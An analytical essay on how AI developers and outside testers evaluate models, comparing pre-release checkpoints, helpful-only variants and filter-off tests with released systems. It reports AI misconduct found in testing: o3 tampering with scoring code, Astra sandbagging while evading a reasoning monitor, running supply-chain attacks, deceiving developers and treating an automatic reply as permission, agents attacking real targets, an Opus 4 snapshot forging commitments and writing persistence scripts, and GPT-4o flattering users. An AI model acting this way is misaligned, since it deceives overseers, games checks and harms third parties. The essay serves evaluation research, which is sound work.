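OpenAI again used human red teaming for o3 and o4-mini, with testers comparing answers to requests that included images. OpenAI supplied several near-final checkpoints over the course of testing and grouped their results together. Testers generally perceived o3 and o4-mini as safer than o1.

A pooled result averages scores across versions, so it may not match any model that users received. The released model may be better than the average if the checkpoints became safer over time, but if the last one got worse, good results from earlier checkpoints could hide the decline. Separate results for each checkpoint would show which of these happened, though with smaller samples. OpenAI gives only the combined scores.

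The GPT-5 card reports that Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks attacking gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, "across multiple checkpoints". More than 70 experts took part, and automated tools added almost a million conversations. The team concluded that the model had one of the strongest safety profiles among OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether later checkpoints did better than earlier ones.

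OpenAI was slightly more precise about a comparison in which biologists tried to get help with bioweapons from gpt-5-thinking and o3. It wrote that all the testing was on gpt-5-thinking, with a "minority fraction" on earlier checkpoints as well. The testers preferred gpt-5-thinking on safety 60% of the time (confidence interval 53% to 67%). The interval accounts for chance in the sample but not for any difference in how the earlier checkpoints behaved.

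For a third GPT-5 result, OpenAI says that it tested an earlier version but soon drops the qualification. It had a monitor read the chains of thought of o3 and "a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking" in conversations resembling normal use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of the near-final model's. In the next paragraph, OpenAI attributes the 2.1% to gpt-5-thinking. It repeats the figure much later in the card, beside Apollo Research's results, again without mentioning the near-final version, so a reader who starts there has no reason to suspect that the rate belongs to an earlier model.

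Anthropic's sandbagging check on Claude Opus 4.6 drew its 1,000 transcripts from four snapshots, which weakens its evidence about the released model. If Anthropic divided the transcripts evenly, about 250 came from the final snapshot. When a search finds no cases in *n* independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). This limit is 0.3% for 1,000 transcripts but 1.2% for 250, and both figures assume the search would catch every case. The earlier snapshots can help reveal a problem that develops during training, but they add much less evidence about the released model.

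The o3 card has other record-keeping problems. Its web page gives the publication date as 1 March 2024, but OpenAI confirms in the GPT-5 card that it released o3 in April 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section on how well a monitor can understand o3's chain of thought. One sentence there, probably left over from another card, names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the model being assessed, but the results that follow are for o3. The section doesn't identify which version of o3 OpenAI used.

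### What outside testers received

METR's access is the easiest to follow from one release to the next. For GPT-4.5, it had access to an earlier checkpoint for 7 days. For o3 and o4-mini, it had access to earlier checkpoints and worked for 15 days. It spent three weeks on GPT-5, but OpenAI doesn't say which version it tested.

OpenAI also shared some of its internal GPT-4.5 results with METR. METR ran quick experiments using a scaffold designed for o1 and placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, which matched OpenAI's results. According to OpenAI, METR considers this a promising way for outsiders to verify a developer's results. It could also help when the released model differs from the one tested. An outside group that had confirmed the developer's results for an earlier checkpoint would have more reason to trust the developer's results for the final one, as long as the developer used the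 same methods for both.

For o3, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. This statement alone doesn't show which version produced each result. METR's results came from earlier checkpoints. The summaries of work by Apollo and by Pattern Labs, a security company, simply refer to o3 and o4-mini. The US and UK government institutes had access to "these versions", and the UK institute also received an early version of the safeguards.

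The distinction matters for METR's finding that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its performance. In one task, where it had to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. These results measure propensity, and more training could have made cheating rarer or more frequent. OpenAI does not report repeating the experiments on the launch candidate, so METR's 1% is evidence that o3's training produced such behaviour, but only a rough guide to how often the released model cheats.

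The table of SecureBio's results for GPT-5 lists "gpt-5-thinking July 13" and "gpt-5-thinking-helpful-only July 26", which are dated 25 and 12 days before the launch. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the dates refer to versions or to test runs. They probably refer to versions, because the name of an older model in the same table includes a date, "o3-helpful-only-2025-04-03". Either way, readers learn more from the dates than from the name "gpt-5-thinking" alone, and OpenAI could easily have provided dates for every outside result.

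Safeguards were also unfinished during some of the GPT-5 tests. The biologists who compared GPT-5 with o3 worked with a prototype of the monitoring system. The UK AI Security Institute received prototypes of the safeguards and found a jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI wrote that it was patching this weakness.

METR argues for testing earlier versions because a model can be dangerous before its release. If METR had found serious risks in GPT-5, such as the ability to sabotage AI research, the best time to act would have passed before it got access. By then, OpenAI could have been using the model internally, and thieves could have stolen the weights. METR therefore wants such assessments before or during training, with a margin for later improvement. It judged that its reassuring conclusions about GPT-5 would probably still hold after another advance as large as the one from o3 to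 GPT-5. An early test with a stated margin can support a claim about a later version, and for dangers that arise inside the company before release, it is more useful than even a perfect test at release.

### Why some tests can't wait for the final version

OpenAI doesn't explain in these cards why it used earlier checkpoints for particular tests. The amount of human work involved is the most likely reason. For GPT-5, more than 400 outside testers and experts contributed over 5,000 hours, and OpenAI gives the length of several campaigns:

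| Work on GPT-5 | Duration |
|---|---|
| Attacks by 19 biologists through the programming interface | 10 days (about 380 hours of work) |
| Attacks on the safeguards by FAR.AI, a research organization | 1 week (80 hours of work) |
| Attacks through connected services, such as email, by two outside groups | 2 weeks |
| METR's assessment of autonomy | 3 weeks |
| Microsoft's red teaming | Several weeks |

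Testers can work in parallel, so the total time isn't the sum of these periods. But if every result had to come from the released weights, OpenAI would have needed to leave the finished model unchanged for at least three weeks before releasing it. More money wouldn't shorten this much, because the 19 biologists needed about eight hours of work for each jailbreak they reported and built on one another's discoveries as they went. Automated tests don't have this delay, which explains why OpenAI could repeat them at the end.

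Keeping a model unchanged also means giving up the improvements that further post-training would bring. Some changes come from the testing itself. The two groups that attacked GPT-5 through connected services reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed the safeguards before release, so the released system differed from the one they had tested.

OpenAI should fix known weaknesses even if the fixes make its earlier test results less accurate. Repeating the whole campaign after every fix would probably reveal new weaknesses and could delay the release indefinitely. A developer has to decide which tests a change could affect and repeat those. It should then state in the card which tests it repeated.

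Developers also need to choose which settings and safeguards to test. OpenAI didn't rerun its safety tests on the more powerful pro setting of gpt-5-thinking, but it did rerun the biology tests, because the model was near the High threshold in biology and the setting could improve its scores. It also reused the automated filters from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, and copied their test results into the GPT-5 card without retesting them. For the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where most use takes place, and capability tests at the highest, to obtain an upper bound.

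New models also arrive quickly. Between 5 December 2024 and 27 February 2025, OpenAI launched o1, an improved o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5. Waiting three weeks for each of these four launches would have filled the whole twelve weeks. The pace was no slower in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) is dated 26 June, the card for the general release followed on 9 July, and the August supplement came four weeks later.

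A limited preview like GPT-5.6's could give outside testers more time to examine the release version, provided that the developer doesn't change the weights before the public gets them. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave the models to a small group of trusted partners and planned a general release in the following weeks.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The dispute over this practice reached the press in April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations and that the testing had become less thorough, according to the summary in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) notes that the company used to allow months.

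GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, went through six months of testing, while testers had days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the testing. Testing that lasts a week or two could miss such capabilities on any version of a model.

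OpenAI's cards partly support this account. METR had 7 days with GPT-4.5 and 15 with o3, far less than six months. But some testers had longer. The Gray Swan arena, for example, received o3-mini almost four weeks before its release. This was possible because OpenAI supplied an unfinished version, a practice that former employees went on to criticize.

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called it "bad practice" for a company to release a different model from the one it had tested. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company also pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that the company cited its testing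 of "near final" models as a sign that it still prioritized safety.

OpenAI could support its claim that the versions are "nearly identical" by publishing results from the same tests on both. It had done this once, for o1-preview, but those results don't support the claim, since the final model did much better than the near-final one at repairing software. The claim may well be true of o3-mini, where OpenAI described the later training as small, but OpenAI published no paired scores for that model, so outsiders can't check.

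The former employee's rule is too strict if it forbids any change after testing, because it would also forbid repairs. But it rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, which should show that any difference between the model it evaluated and the one it released doesn't matter. OpenAI had largely accepted this for automated tests by early 2025, when it repeated them on the launched GPT-4.5. It had no equivalent for red teaming or METR's work.

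The reports included a related complaint about a much larger gap between models. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to find out how much a determined misuser might get from them. The Financial Times found that it had done so only with older, less capable models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the commitment but told the newspaper that the public deserved to know if OpenAI wasn't following through on it.

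As The Decoder points out, the only fine-tuned model with results in the o3-mini card is GPT-4o. On three computer tasks related to laboratory work, the fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded at one 10% of the time and never at the other two. A version of o3-mini without safety training, working through a web browser, failed at the first task but succeeded 92% of the time at each of the others. The fine-tuned GPT-4o was therefore a poor guide to what a fine-tuned o3-mini could do, and the near-final checkpoint would have been a far better one.

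## What do tests on a model without its safeguards show?

Developers also test versions of a model that they don't intend to release to the public, such as helpful-only models. In other tests, they leave the model unchanged and switch off the filters around it. Both kinds of test estimate what the underlying model can do, but not how often the public service gives harmful help, because that also depends on the safeguards the testers removed.

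### Why developers remove the safeguards

Refusals can hide what a model knows. OpenAI had nine experts ask the pre-mitigation version of o1 for help with radiological and nuclear weapons. After further review, 32 of the 42 conversations were rated Low risk and 10 were rated Medium. Safety training made o1 refuse the riskier prompts but left its knowledge largely intact. The safety-trained version got 70% on 87 multiple-choice questions about expert nuclear and radiological knowledge, roughly the same as the pre-mitigation version.

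Refusals may also stop working. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if a developer publishes only results obtained with safeguards on, a model can look less dangerous than it would be if people found jailbreaks after release. Someone who stole the weights wouldn't need a jailbreak, because the filters run separately from the model and further training could remove the refusals. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them.

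Developers also use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they have to measure its ability separately from those safeguards. Otherwise, a model that refused every biology question would score badly on biology, and its developer could conclude that it didn't need to refuse them. Anthropic tests helpful-only models for dangerous abilities too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, reports that the biology tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included helpful-only variants.

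### Low scores from a model that refuses

It is easy to mistake a refusing model's low score for a lack of ability. Astra passed OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge only when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, and the published percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Astra's score depends heavily on what one does with those 16:

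| Treatment of the 16 unanswered questions | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 63.3% |
| Assume random guesses among four choices | 70.0% |
| Leave them out | 86.4% |
| Count them all as right | 90.0% |

OpenAI published the first and last of these figures. To reach the 80% threshold, Astra would have needed to correctly answer 10 of the 16 questions it refused. It was right on 38 of the 44 questions it did answer, so it seems likely that it would have reached the threshold, unless it refused mainly the questions it found hardest. A helpful-only model's answers to the same 16 questions would be better evidence than either extreme.

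Counting every refusal as a success gives a cautious upper limit for this set of questions, but it is a poor way to track progress between models, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI found that Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training, not to a change in ability.

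How refusals are scored can reverse a comparison. If OpenAI had left refused questions out of Astra's virology score, as SecureBio did, the score would have risen from 55.78% to about 60.2%, above SecureBio's 57.8%. The test has only 322 questions, so chance could explain the remaining difference.

Sometimes a model refuses so consistently that it has no meaningful score. The safety-trained o1 wouldn't write political messages for one of the persuasion studies, so OpenAI reported only the pre-mitigation version, whose messages people preferred to GPT-4o's in 47.1% of comparisons. This figure is some evidence of how persuasively o1 can write, but it doesn't measure how often the released o1 would have agreed to write such messages.

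Refusals are fairly easy to notice, but a model could also choose wrong answers on purpose, and removing its refusal training wouldn't necessarily prevent that. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it does this on its own, but it does mean that a low score from a helpful-only model isn't conclusive either.

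### GPT-6 Astra with and without refusals

OpenAI gives scores for both Astra and a helpful-only version on some of its harder biology tests. These tests concern Critical capability, which covers areas where OpenAI has trained its public models to refuse many requests.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of small changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
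| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Choosing proteins that bind to a target (a test OpenAI is retiring) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The helpful-only scores support the claim that the underlying model is below Critical on these tasks, because even a version without refusal training stayed well short of every threshold. The scores for Astra itself support a narrower claim about how the model performs with its safety training in place. Alone, they could not rule out that refusals were hiding a much greater ability. The two columns are close together, so refusals probably made little difference here.

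In these tests, the models predict the results of laboratory experiments from data, so neither column shows how likely Astra is to help a customer who asks it to design a dangerous virus. To estimate how often the public service gives harmful help, OpenAI would have to send it harmful requests with the filters on and examine the responses.

On the first test, the helpful-only version unexpectedly did worse than the public one. OpenAI calls it a "new helpful-only model", and its different training may have reduced its skill, or the gap may be chance. The o1 card reports a more extreme case, in which OpenAI asked models to find a published virus genome in an online archive. The safety-trained o1-preview succeeded in 100% of its runs and the pre-mitigation version in 0%. The task was harmless and each version had only ten runs, so a technical problem such as misused tools is a plausible cause.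 On machine-learning competitions, by contrast, the pre-mitigation o1 won at least a bronze medal about 27% of the time, compared with 24% for the safety-trained version.

A helpful-only score is not automatically an upper limit for the released model, because it comes from another set of weights. The developer still has to argue that the two models have similar abilities. Testing both is a sensible precaution, though the developer then has to decide which score to publish.

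### The highest score from several versions

OpenAI sometimes publishes the higher of the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores. The o1 card charts how often models completed "agentic tasks", multi-step jobs on a computer such as setting up a language model on a server. According to a footnote, the chart shows the higher pass rate from either the pre-mitigation or the post-mitigation o1 "for ease of visualization". OpenAI did the same for o1-preview and o1-mini. If it chose the higher rate task by task, neighbouring bars with the same label may come from different models.

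Reporting the higher rate was a cautious choice for OpenAI's conclusion that no model could complete the main tasks, because if the better of two versions can't do something, the other can't either. In the few runs that passed the automatic check, the models had left out major parts of the work. The safety-trained o1-preview often refused to recreate OpenAI's programming interface, which lowered its results on some subtasks, and using the higher rate corrects for such refusals. But readers can't tell from the chart how often the safety-trained o1 completed a particular subtask.

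The same problem can arise in a table. For the test on a human protein, OpenAI's table gives the higher of Astra's two results, which was the ordinary version's 0.40. On the coronavirus test, the higher result was the helpful-only version's 0.45. A card that listed only these two scores under "Astra" would describe a model that doesn't exist, since neither version got both.

Testing more snapshots makes it harder to tell which one produced the highest score. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. The highest score could come from a partly trained model or from a helpful-only one that Anthropic would never release to the public.

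The highest score among several snapshots also tends to overstate ability, because it is likely to be one that chance has raised. Suppose four snapshots are equally able and chance shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The highest score will, on average, be about 4 points above their true ability. This does no harm to a rule-out, where overestimating the model is the safer mistake. But comparing the maximum with a single score from an older model is misleading, because the new model will seem to have improved even if it hasn't.

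The highest score among several checkpoints can also reflect a fault in the test. In the protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, each question had five candidates and exactly one right answer, but the test wasn't meant to reveal that only one was right. Some interim checkpoints of Astra inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software, which contained the phrase "single_true". If one of them had scored highest, the developer might have mistaken the effect of the leak for skill in biology.

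Developers can keep the benefit of reporting a maximum score by adding one line beside it that lists each version's name and score. OpenAI listed the scores by version in its text on the human-protein test.

### Tests with the filters switched off

Switching off a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so a result from a test without the filter can apply to the released model more directly than a result from a helpful-only model. It still doesn't show how the public service behaves, because the filter is on there.

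The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a test of Astra on 28 September 2026. It gave a pre-release version security work in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, to see whether the model would attack software outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

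AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, whereas a human supervisor might have refused permission.

The 29.2% is evidence that the model will sometimes do this when it has the opportunity and no filter stops it, but it isn't the rate of such attacks that customers should expect. AISI notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. The rate in the same simulation would fall to 14.6% if those safeguards stopped half of the attacks, and to about 1.5% if they stopped 95%. These figures are illustrative, since AISI's test didn't measure how well the classifiers work. Most customers also don't give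 a model tasks that resemble this simulation, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed that the environment wasn't real.

Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could have a higher completion rate than older models without trying more often. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than its predecessors, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI, however, ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be correct, because Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary programming and worse in the security scenarios AISI chose.

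GPT-5.6 Sol had itself been tested without its cyber classifiers. In a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models in July 2026, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet in 10 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol with its classifiers disabled. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. The public couldn't have reproduced the test exactly, but that didn't protect the people these agents targeted. Testers who remove a safeguard need to contain the model some other way.

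A later test shows ability more clearly. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run with their safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for Astra and 12 of 12 for its successor. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but with so few runs the true success rate could still be as low as about 78% (at 95% confidence).

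The test was easier than a real attack, partly because a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended and there were no human defenders. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum, and better tools or a larger budget could improve them. Preventing such attacks through the public service therefore depends heavily on the safeguards. A criminal with a normal account would have to get past OpenAI's filters and monitoring, gain access to the target and then avoid its security staff. We can learn little from AISI's test about how hard those steps would be.

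### Why the safeguards need their own test

OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are strong enough for a model this capable. In its September 2026 post on the path to Astra, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in well-protected systems. They must also deal with unauthorized actions by the model itself. Tests with the filters off help establish why such safeguards are necessary, but someone has to attack the system with the filters on to find out whether they work.

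Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how well they work together. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 1% of the requests will succeed. But a disguised request may get past both, and if the filter misses everything the model misses, 10% will succeed. Only a test of the two together can show which figure is closer to the truth. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's main jailbreak tests, which it ran without its production safeguards, measure "one layer of robustness".

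Attackers can also try again. In one set of tests, OpenAI used automated attackers that adapted to Astra's answers, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt, which is a demanding standard. If 1% of attempts work, independently of one another, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The public service may resist attacks better than the model alone because it can respond to suspicious users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so a tester who hasn't been flagged will get fewer refusals than a flagged attacker would.

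A developer also can't assume that safeguards will hold as well in the next version. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that both GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and that it therefore adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas. If OpenAI had reused GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak results, it would have missed the decline. The adjustment changed the safeguards again, so results from before it don't describe the refusals users encounter.

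According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf, and later found two new security flaws in the released system. CAISI at first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws, but it got past those protections about half the time by combining the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent. The flaws were in the software around the model, so even a thorough test of a helpful-only version would have missed them.

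## How much can a model change between testing and release?

Further training after a test can change a model's scores considerably. For example, the final o1-preview solved almost 50% more software tasks than its near-final version. Outsiders can rarely measure such changes because they need access to two versions of the same model. AISI had this access in spring 2026, when it tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

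### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of partners that maintain important software. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported its results on two simulated networks. In "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt. It was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It never finished "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial control systems.

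AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which did better on both networks, according to AISI's May post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the first checkpoint scored 0 in 10 on Cooling Tower.

| Simulated network | First checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | Fisher's exact test, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
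| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | p = 0.37 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | p = 0.21 |

The success rate on The Last Ones doubled, from 3 of 10 attempts to 6 of 10, but ten attempts per checkpoint are very few. If the checkpoints were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test).

This doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally able. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. The change was also in the same direction on both networks, and an exact test that combines them gives p = 0.07. That suggests an improvement, but these counts alone don't give me much confidence about its size.

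With 30 attempts per checkpoint and the same proportions, 9 successes against 18, the p-value would have been about 0.04. Planning for 30 attempts would still be risky, because the observed gap often comes out smaller than the true one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly these numbers:

| True success rates of the two versions | Attempts needed with each version |
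|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 50 |
| 30% and 45% | 175 |
| 7% and 12% | 580 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,500 |

Fifty attempts with each checkpoint could use up to 10 billion tokens, so it's understandable that AISI made ten. Rare behaviour is even harder to compare. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts, and it would take thousands of attempts to notice that a later version cheated twice as often. Testers can learn more from each attempt by counting the steps a model completes, as AISI also does, because a run that stops at step 30 then scores higher than one that stops at step 3.

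Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the newer one was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. The comparison is indirect because the two checkpoints weren't run on all the same benchmarks, and the index includes AISI's simulations. Still, it is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the 20 attempts on The Last Ones.

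Epoch AI identifies the stronger version as the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, but AISI says only that it was "newer". If Epoch AI is right, AISI's April post described a weaker model than the one partners were already using, though both had the same name. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks they weren't necessarily wrong, because they relied on results from the early version.

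### o3-preview and the released o3

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower on one test than the o3 it had presented in December 2024. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, tested both versions on the same set, ARC-AGI-1. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the December results, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives those for the released model.

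| Version and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% |
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released o3, low reasoning | 41% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 76% and 53%, which gives a p-value of about 0.001 for a set of 100 puzzles. At medium reasoning, the released o3 returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked these as wrong. Even if all 7 had been correct, it would have scored only 60%.

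It's much harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the computing budget. "Low" means different things for the two versions. The low-compute run of o3-preview cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*), or about $17 per puzzle. The released o3 at medium reasoning cost $2.52 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. Prices on different puzzles are only a rough measure of computing, but they suggest that even the "low" preview had a much larger budget.

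The computing budget clearly affects the score. The high-compute setting gave o3-preview about 172 times as much computing and raised its score by 12 points. The released o3 also gained 12 points between low and medium reasoning. But OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was also a different model, which could process images and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but hadn't trained the released o3 directly on it. Some of the drop may therefore reflect less practice on this kind of puzzle rather than weaker reasoning in general.

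Separating these causes would require running both models with the same amount of computing, but OpenAI indicated that the preview's level wasn't available for the released o3. ARC Prize tried the released model at its high reasoning setting, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on the other 63. The answers that came back first were also more accurate, so ARC Prize rightly left this result off its leaderboard.

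AISI's comparison avoids this problem because it gave both checkpoints the same limit of 100 million tokens. AISI also found that changing the limit can change the results of a single model. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved only five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks on every attempt. Without that limit, it solved all six on every attempt.

Months passed between o3-preview and the released o3, an unusually long gap, and OpenAI didn't present them as near-identical checkpoints. Still, the case shows that a later version under the same name can score lower. For the skill ARC-AGI-1 measures, using o3-preview's results to rule out a capability in o3 would have been cautious, but anyone who bought access to o3 because of the December scores would have been disappointed.

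### The early and the released Claude Opus 4

Late training can also change what a model tends to do. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave Apollo Research an early snapshot to test for scheming. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed more than any other model it had studied. In one run, the snapshot forged a legal commitment with fake signatures and wrote scripts meant to restore its preferred policy after that policy was removed, although the scripts wouldn't have worked. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, even inside the company.

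Anthropic published this advice in its system card for Claude 4 and said it had no results from the same tests for the final model. Based partly on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, it believed the final model's behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". Anthropic was arguing that a bad result no longer applied, which is a carry-over claim in reverse.

Apollo Research later ran its tests on the released model, and *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compares the two versions. In one condition, the "strong goal nudge", Apollo gave the model a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and told it that nothing else mattered. In the other condition, Apollo only stated the goal or, in one task, gave no goal.

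| Condition | Tasks in which the released model schemed less | Tasks in which it schemed more | Overall scheming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong goal nudge | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| No nudge or no goal | 5 | 1 | About half the earlier rate |

Anthropic's reassurance was therefore only partly right. Without a nudge, the released model schemed much less than the snapshot, but still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With a strong nudge, Apollo found no significant improvement over the snapshot.

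Apollo calculated the overall rates by pooling all the runs from seven tasks. In the condition without a nudge, the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions don't overlap, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. But seven artificial tasks are a small sample of the situations in which a model might scheme. Apollo also became unsure whether its advice against deployment had been appropriate or too cautious, because it's hard to predict from these tests how a model will behave in real use.

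It's not clear why the improvement was limited to the condition without a nudge. Anthropic attributed Apollo's original findings largely to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful system prompts, and then trained the model to resist them. If so, one might expect the strong nudge to lose much of its effect. Perhaps the new training mainly covered openly harmful instructions, such as requests to sell drugs, and didn't change how the model responds to an instruction to pursue clean energy above everything else.

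### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and expected the change to be fairly subtle, but the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. On the night of 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

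According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals it combined in reinforcement learning for this update. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

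OpenAI had tested the same checkpoint it released. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. None of its tests before deployment specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

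Similar scores on a developer's standard tests support a carry-over claim only about the properties those tests measure. A developer who relied on such scores to conclude that two checkpoints behave alike would have missed the change in GPT-4o. That change was large enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update, but OpenAI reported no measured rate of sycophancy for either version in its account, so we can't compare the size of the change with the changes in Opus 4.

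### What late training did to refusals and conduct

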